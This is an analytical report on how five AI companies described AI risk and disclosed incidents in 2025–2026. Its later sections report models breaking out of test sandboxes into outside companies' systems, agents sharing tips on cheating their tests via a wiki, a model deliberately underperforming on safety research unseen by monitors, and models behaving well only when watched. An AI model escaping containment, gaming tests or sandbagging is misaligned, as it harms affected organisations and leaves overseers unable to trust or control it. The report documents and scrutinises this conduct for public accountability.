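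His treatment of alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, is less convincing. He writes that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests", because nobody would adopt an agent they could not trust. But people adopt products they later regret. Meta's own policy for catastrophic risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also describes models that behave well only when they recognise that someone is testing or monitoring them, and an agent's popularity would not reveal this behaviour.

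*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a critical blog post, calls the letter's central argument a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Regulators could also demand independent audits or make companies liable for harm. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the letter appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. The letter does not mention that incident, though it cites the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that open models help defenders.

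#### Weights cannot be recalled

The standard objection to open weights is that a release is permanent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of these things, and users can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Zuckerberg's plan to adjust if harmful examples emerge would work for Muse Wonder, but not for copies of Muse Spark Open already on other people's machines.

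Meta's framework covers how dangerous a model could become after someone has tampered with it. Meta says that before an open release it trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its ability, and assumes that adversaries will do the same. In cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten tries at each. A model that stays below 75 per cent success in every category counts as moderate risk or lower. One that reaches 75 per cent in any category counts provisionally as high risk, and Meta delays deployment until it has tested the model on realistic networks and code.

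This is the right question, but the answer can go out of date. Under the framework, Meta tests a model with the tools that exist at the time, and better tools may make the same weights more dangerous a year later. Meta says Muse Spark Open met its thresholds and had additional safety training, but on the day of release it had published only a model card and said the full evaluation report would be "available soon".

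The practical risk from this model is probably small. Lambert ranks it behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models released earlier, so someone looking for a dangerous open model already had better options. This argument holds only while Meta is behind, and Meta says it wants American open models to be the best in the world.

The August letter also included a promise that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. Under the April framework, the chief AI officer or an official under him approved deployments, so the directors' role is a real addition on paper. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace the directors, and the October announcement of Muse Spark Open does not describe what the board did.

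### Google DeepMind: risk as a research programme

Most of Google DeepMind's public statements about AI risk come from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn he said the world should take AI as seriously as climate change and proposed an international scientific panel like the one for climate. The two dangers he usually names are people using AI to do harm and increasingly autonomous systems getting out of control. In 2025, when asked for the odds of catastrophe, he declined to give a number but said the risk was more than zero and probably not negligible.

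In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of about 145 pages by Rohin Shah and colleagues, with a blog post for general readers. The researchers consider it plausible that developers will build AI at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults by 2030, and they sort the possible harms by cause. Misuse is when a person asks the AI for something harmful. Misalignment is when the AI knowingly does something its developers did not intend. Mistakes are harms that nobody intended or foresaw, and structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, companies and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

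The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It proposes countering misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the weights from theft and restricting who can use the riskiest functions. It proposes two layers of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge answers they could not check alone. The second is to monitor the model and limit its access, as if it were an untrustworthy employee, in case training has failed.

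The paper is better evidence of serious effort than a spokesperson's assurance, because readers can check and criticise its proposals and the authors admit that much of the work remains undone. Its scope is also convenient for the company, because it leaves structural risks to others. Competitive pressure to release models too early is largely a structural risk, and it was the one that worried Google's critics that same month.

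#### The missing Gemini reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report on 25 March 2025, eight days before the paper, and soon let anyone use it for free. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after launch. Outside researchers complained that it contained too little information about dangerous abilities for them to judge the tests, and Google later added more.

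In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. It accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess risks and be open about how it did so. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Whether Google broke its promise depends on how strictly one reads it, because the Seoul text set no deadline and allowed companies to withhold sensitive details. The "experimental" label is still a poor excuse, because a safety report is useful when people can read it before or while they are exposed to the model, and the public already had access. Google's answer about outside testers addressed whether testing took place, but the complaint was mostly that nobody outside could see the results in time. Google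 did better in November 2025, when it published a separate report with Gemini 3 Pro on how the model had done under the company's policy for severe risks.

### xAI: the founder's warnings and the company's silence

Elon Musk signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He founded xAI that month and announced it in July, arguing that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. In 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent. Neither Zuckerberg nor Hassabis has publicly given a figure that high.

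xAI has given reporters little help in finding out what it does about AI risk. After Musk bought Twitter, now X, the company replied automatically to press emails with a poop emoji. xAI, which took over X in 2025, has answered questions about its chatbot, Grok, with the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". When xAI does explain itself, it usually posts on X, where it can choose which questions to address.

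In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It promised to publish the prompts, review changes to them and monitor the bot around the clock. xAI's explanation was specific and the measures addressed the cause it gave, but it did not name the person responsible. It also effectively admitted that one employee could rewrite the instructions of a widely used chatbot without anyone checking.

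Two months later Grok praised Hitler and produced antisemitic posts. xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and said that a code update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. It stressed that the fault was separate from the underlying language model. The company listed the instructions it held responsible, including one that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please" its users. His explanation places more of the responsibility on users, but the company's account, which attributes the behaviour to text xAI had written, is better supported.

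#### Apologies that no one at xAI wrote

Around the start of 2026, X users were using Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised or admitted to lapses in its safeguards, but they were quoting the chatbot's output. Grok had generated a heartfelt apology when one user asked for it, and a defiant refusal to apologise when another user asked for that. Neither response was evidence of what xAI knew, regretted or planned to do.

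The error mattered because readers came away thinking that xAI had taken responsibility, when its press address was still sending out the automated line. xAI had also made the mistake easier by posting its July apology, a real company statement, from the Grok account, which mostly carries generated replies. A reporter therefore can't tell from the account name alone whether a person wrote a post.

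In the statements that people did write, Musk at first blamed Grok's users, saying that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. X first let only paying subscribers generate images in replies. In mid-January, while regulators in several countries were investigating, it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

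#### Musk under oath

Musk answered questions about safety in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He had tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer confronted him about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". Musk also admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" are, although xAI issues them.

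The phrase may have caused some of that confusion, since these documents are usually called model cards or system cards. The confusion is still telling in someone who was suing a rival for abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, the day after the Hitler posts. xAI published one in August.

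### Speakers, dangers and evidence

Clegg came closest to being a communications chief who argued about AI risk in his own name. Otherwise, the chief executives speak for all three companies on the subject. Hassabis also has the support of researchers who publish at length. Zuckerberg's letters read as personal philosophy and are sometimes hard to reconcile with Meta's framework. xAI's position is often hard to distinguish from Musk's latest post.

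They also worry about different things. Zuckerberg fears that too few people will control superintelligence, so he wants to spread it widely. Hassabis fears misuse and loss of control, which can both be reasons to restrict access. Musk's forecast is the gravest, but the failures xAI has had to explain were ordinary ones involving unreviewed changes and missing safeguards.

Signed commitments are a poor guide to which company is more careful. Google signed the EU code that Meta's Kaplan rejected, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, in the same month that Grok praised Hitler. Published test results are better evidence, and Google DeepMind and Meta are well ahead of xAI in publishing them. But all three companies have released a major model before the public could read a full account of its safety tests: Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI with Grok 4, and Meta with Muse Spark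 Open, as recently as October 2026.

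## How OpenAI and Anthropic have described AI risk in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic write at length about what could go wrong with their models, in system cards, incident reports and, in Anthropic's case, a share prospectus. Both also buy television advertising, where these risks hardly appear.

### What the advertisements sold

OpenAI ran its first Super Bowl advertisement in February 2025, about two months after Kate Rouch became its chief marketing officer. It placed ChatGPT at the end of a line of inventions that began with fire and the wheel. A September campaign was more modest and probably closer to how people use the product. It showed someone cooking for a date, siblings taking a road trip, and someone learning to do pull-ups. The ads left out risk, which is normal in advertising and fits what Lindsey Held said in 2024 about making AI less scary by showing its practical value.

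Anthropic's "Keep Thinking" campaign, also from September 2025, presented its chatbot, Claude, as a partner for people working on hard problems. It only implied responsibility, by suggesting that customers would still do some of the thinking. Anthropic's advertisements for the February 2026 Super Bowl were blunter. In them, a person asks a chatbot for personal advice, and the chatbot breaks off to promote a product. They closed with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI had announced a month earlier that it would test advertising in ChatGPT.

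Altman called the ads "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers. Rouch replied on X that the real betrayal was control, and that Anthropic thought powerful AI was too dangerous for ordinary people. Marketing chiefs rarely argue about AI risk in public, and Rouch did so to attack a rival's caution. Sasha de Marigny was in charge of Anthropic's brand during both campaigns, but that doesn't show that she wrote any particular line.

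In its Super Bowl ads, Anthropic promised to limit how it makes money from private conversations. That is a kind of responsibility, but it has little to do with cyberattacks or loss of control, the dangers the company writes about most elsewhere.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its IPO. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human involvement. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

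Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. That length is a poor measure of candour. Much of any such section is standard legal caution, and shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so companies have a reason to include too much. After reading the filing closely, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing the danger down. He objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. He also notes that the business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, which many researchers consider one of the riskier things a laboratory can do.

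Still, the prospectus contains a good deal that the advertisements do not. The founders' letter also shows that safety is part of what Anthropic sells. The founders called the company "deeply values-driven" and, according to Ortutay, presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Customers and investors see safety as what sets Anthropic apart from its competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to talk about danger even when the danger is real.

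### The charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature" and arguing that some fear of it was appropriate. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing". He replied to Sacks that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company favoured a federal standard.

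California's SB 53, the law at the centre of the argument, fits Sacks's theory badly. Anthropic had endorsed it, although its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic. A weaker version of the charge still holds, because Anthropic already published the kind of safety policy the law requires, so complying cost it less than it cost some large competitors.

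A month later, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies, in what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection to mid-September, about two months before publication. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such reports as dubious studies meant to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces they needed to check its account.

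A report like this is awkward for Anthropic because its product did the harm, though it also makes the product look capable. But Anthropic also wrote that Claude had overstated its findings and invented some results during the attack, which a company trying to frighten people would probably have left out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of further cases, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse.

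The dispute was sharpest in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was too good at finding security flaws for general release, and gave selected companies access so that they could repair their software first. Altman called this fear-based marketing. The evidence has largely supported Anthropic's warning. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through one of the institute's simulated company networks. Three months later, OpenAI's own models broke into a real company's systems. Altman's point about motive is harder to dismiss, because an accurate warning can also be good marketing.

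### The 2026 intrusions

From July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that models under training or testing had entered outside computer systems without permission.

#### OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described a break-in at the company by an autonomous AI agent system of unknown origin. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI promptly announced its responsibility on 21 July.

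OpenAI (2026) titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title did not indicate that one partner's models had broken into the other's systems, but OpenAI admitted this plainly in the text. It also described the test environment as "highly isolated" and invited security teams to apply for access to its cyber tools.

OpenAI was slow to give more detail. At a round table on 23 July, Greg Brockman avoided reporters' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026), and a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* that Modal Labs' chief technology officer, rather than OpenAI, identified his company's service as the site of a second break-in. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us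 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) drew an embarrassing contrast between OpenAI's brief account and the victim's long technical one.

The full report came out on 26 August. OpenAI's accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the episode a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It also disclosed that agents had reached the internet from OpenAI's supposedly closed systems as early as May, and that an internal team had noticed some of this at the time. The managers who handled a related outage in early July had not understood its significance. So "highly isolated" was wrong when OpenAI published it, although whoever wrote it may not have known.

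Outside researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day. OpenAI had set the terms of their review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a related compromise of OpenAI's own systems that lasted longer, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

That article was mainly about an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents used a little-visited German programming wiki for about two months to swap tips on cheating in their tests. Reuters broke the story in early September. Unnamed employees told it that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on staff, which does not address the claim about executives. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another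 incident* printed in full the company's explanation that it had considered the wiki case "similar to the ones we'd shared" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

The second half of that explanation is fair, since misalignment had until then been a subject for research papers and no American law required disclosure. The first half is weak, because two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about other cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

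OpenAI then changed its practice. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six incident reports. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the total had reached 19 by mid-October. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered many of them only months later. In one that it rated critical, a model got past access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these reports voluntarily, but the dates show how little it knew in July about what its models had been doing.

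#### Anthropic

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, though nobody had accused it of anything. It found three incidents within a day or so, and told the affected organisations and then the public within a week. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) was far more detailed than OpenAI's first statement. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had left the models connected.

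Anthropic also wrote in the post that its cases were "otherwise quite different" from OpenAI's, because it had found them itself, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and the fault was closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

Anthropic withdrew the last of these claims six weeks later. On 9 September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. Further experiments suggested that the models had explained away good evidence that their targets were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking in most reruns even after researchers made it clearer that the targets were real. Anthropic now called the behaviour misaligned and reckless, and disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It gave METR broader access than OpenAI had given, for eight weeks with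 an option to extend.

Few companies retract a favourable account of themselves this openly. But Anthropic had published that account when attention was highest, in a post that presented the company as better than a competitor. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute was the first to disclose a separate case, from its own testing of Mythos 5, which Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

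#### Meta and Google

Neither Meta nor Google disclosed its incident voluntarily. The Information reported Meta's, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it on 5 August. The spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which tested models for all four companies, according to Gold in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta told Osmonbekov (2026), for *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that it would provide a full retrospective once it had the facts. Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" on NPR, in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected Meta's explanation, arguing that misconfigurations are unacceptable when the stakes are this high.

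The Wall Street Journal revealed Google's case in September. Google's models had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular said it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July. In a company statement quoted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Heather Adkins, a security vice president, wrote that Google invests deeply in safe development and had contacted those affected, but she gave no reason for the delay.

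| Incident | First to make it public | Time from company's knowledge to its public statement | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face, without knowing the culprit | One day after making the connection | Company post |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Reuters | Weeks, according to unnamed employees | Company post on X |
| Anthropic, first three | Anthropic | About six days | Company post |
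| Meta | The Information | Unclear | Unnamed spokesperson |
| Google | The Wall Street Journal | About seven weeks, on Irregular's dating | Vice president of security engineering |

None of these statements named a communications chief, and OpenAI had no permanent one at the time. Anthropic has the best record of the four on speed and detail, but both it and OpenAI had to correct their first accounts. In each case, the original version had made the company look better than the corrected one did.

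### TBPN, the dismissals and the lawsuits

In April 2026, OpenAI also bought TBPN, a daily live talk show about the technology business, and placed it under Chris Lehane. The show gives OpenAI a way to reach the public that does not look like a company statement. OpenAI promised that the hosts would keep their editorial independence. Viewers can no longer treat a friendly interview with an OpenAI executive on the show as independent coverage, though ownership does not prove that OpenAI influences what the hosts say about AI risk.

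By the start of October, OpenAI was in a dispute about what its researchers could tell outsiders. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, a week before OpenAI gave its account on X. The company said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disagreed. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

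Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared. A company may reasonably fire people for leaking secrets, even if they work on safety. Still, OpenAI had pointed to METR's review as a reason to trust its account of the Hugging Face breach. If staff now worry that talking to METR could get them fired, future reviews will be less useful, whatever OpenAI intended.

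Less than a month later OpenAI published a finding it could easily have withheld. "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", dated 4 November, reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without admitting it. The model completed about 10 per cent of graded items when researchers presented a coding task as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they presented a matched task as work on capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find the exact cause. The publication suggests that OpenAI does not simply hide bad news about safety. It seems more willing to publish an awkward research result than to let others decide what to disclose.

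Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press reported that the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The allegations are unproven. They concern everyday use, which OpenAI's advertising promotes and its warnings about rogue agents barely mention, and a company could be frank about catastrophic risks while still misleading people about everyday ones.

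### What the public thinks

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said it was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

The polls can't show whether warnings made people afraid, as Sacks's theory predicts, or whether OpenAI's advertising reassured them, as it was presumably meant to. They don't record who saw which message, and in 2026 the warnings coincided with real break-ins, lawsuits and job losses that would have worried people anyway. People who already distrust AI may also pay more attention to alarming statements.

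In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still about half in 2025. Most of that rise came before either company's big advertising campaigns and before Sacks made his accusation, so neither can explain it. The rise coincided with both ChatGPT's first year and the extinction warnings of 2023, and the surveys cannot separate their effects. An experiment could provide better evidence by showing randomly chosen people an advertisement, a warning or nothing, and then asking them all the same questions.
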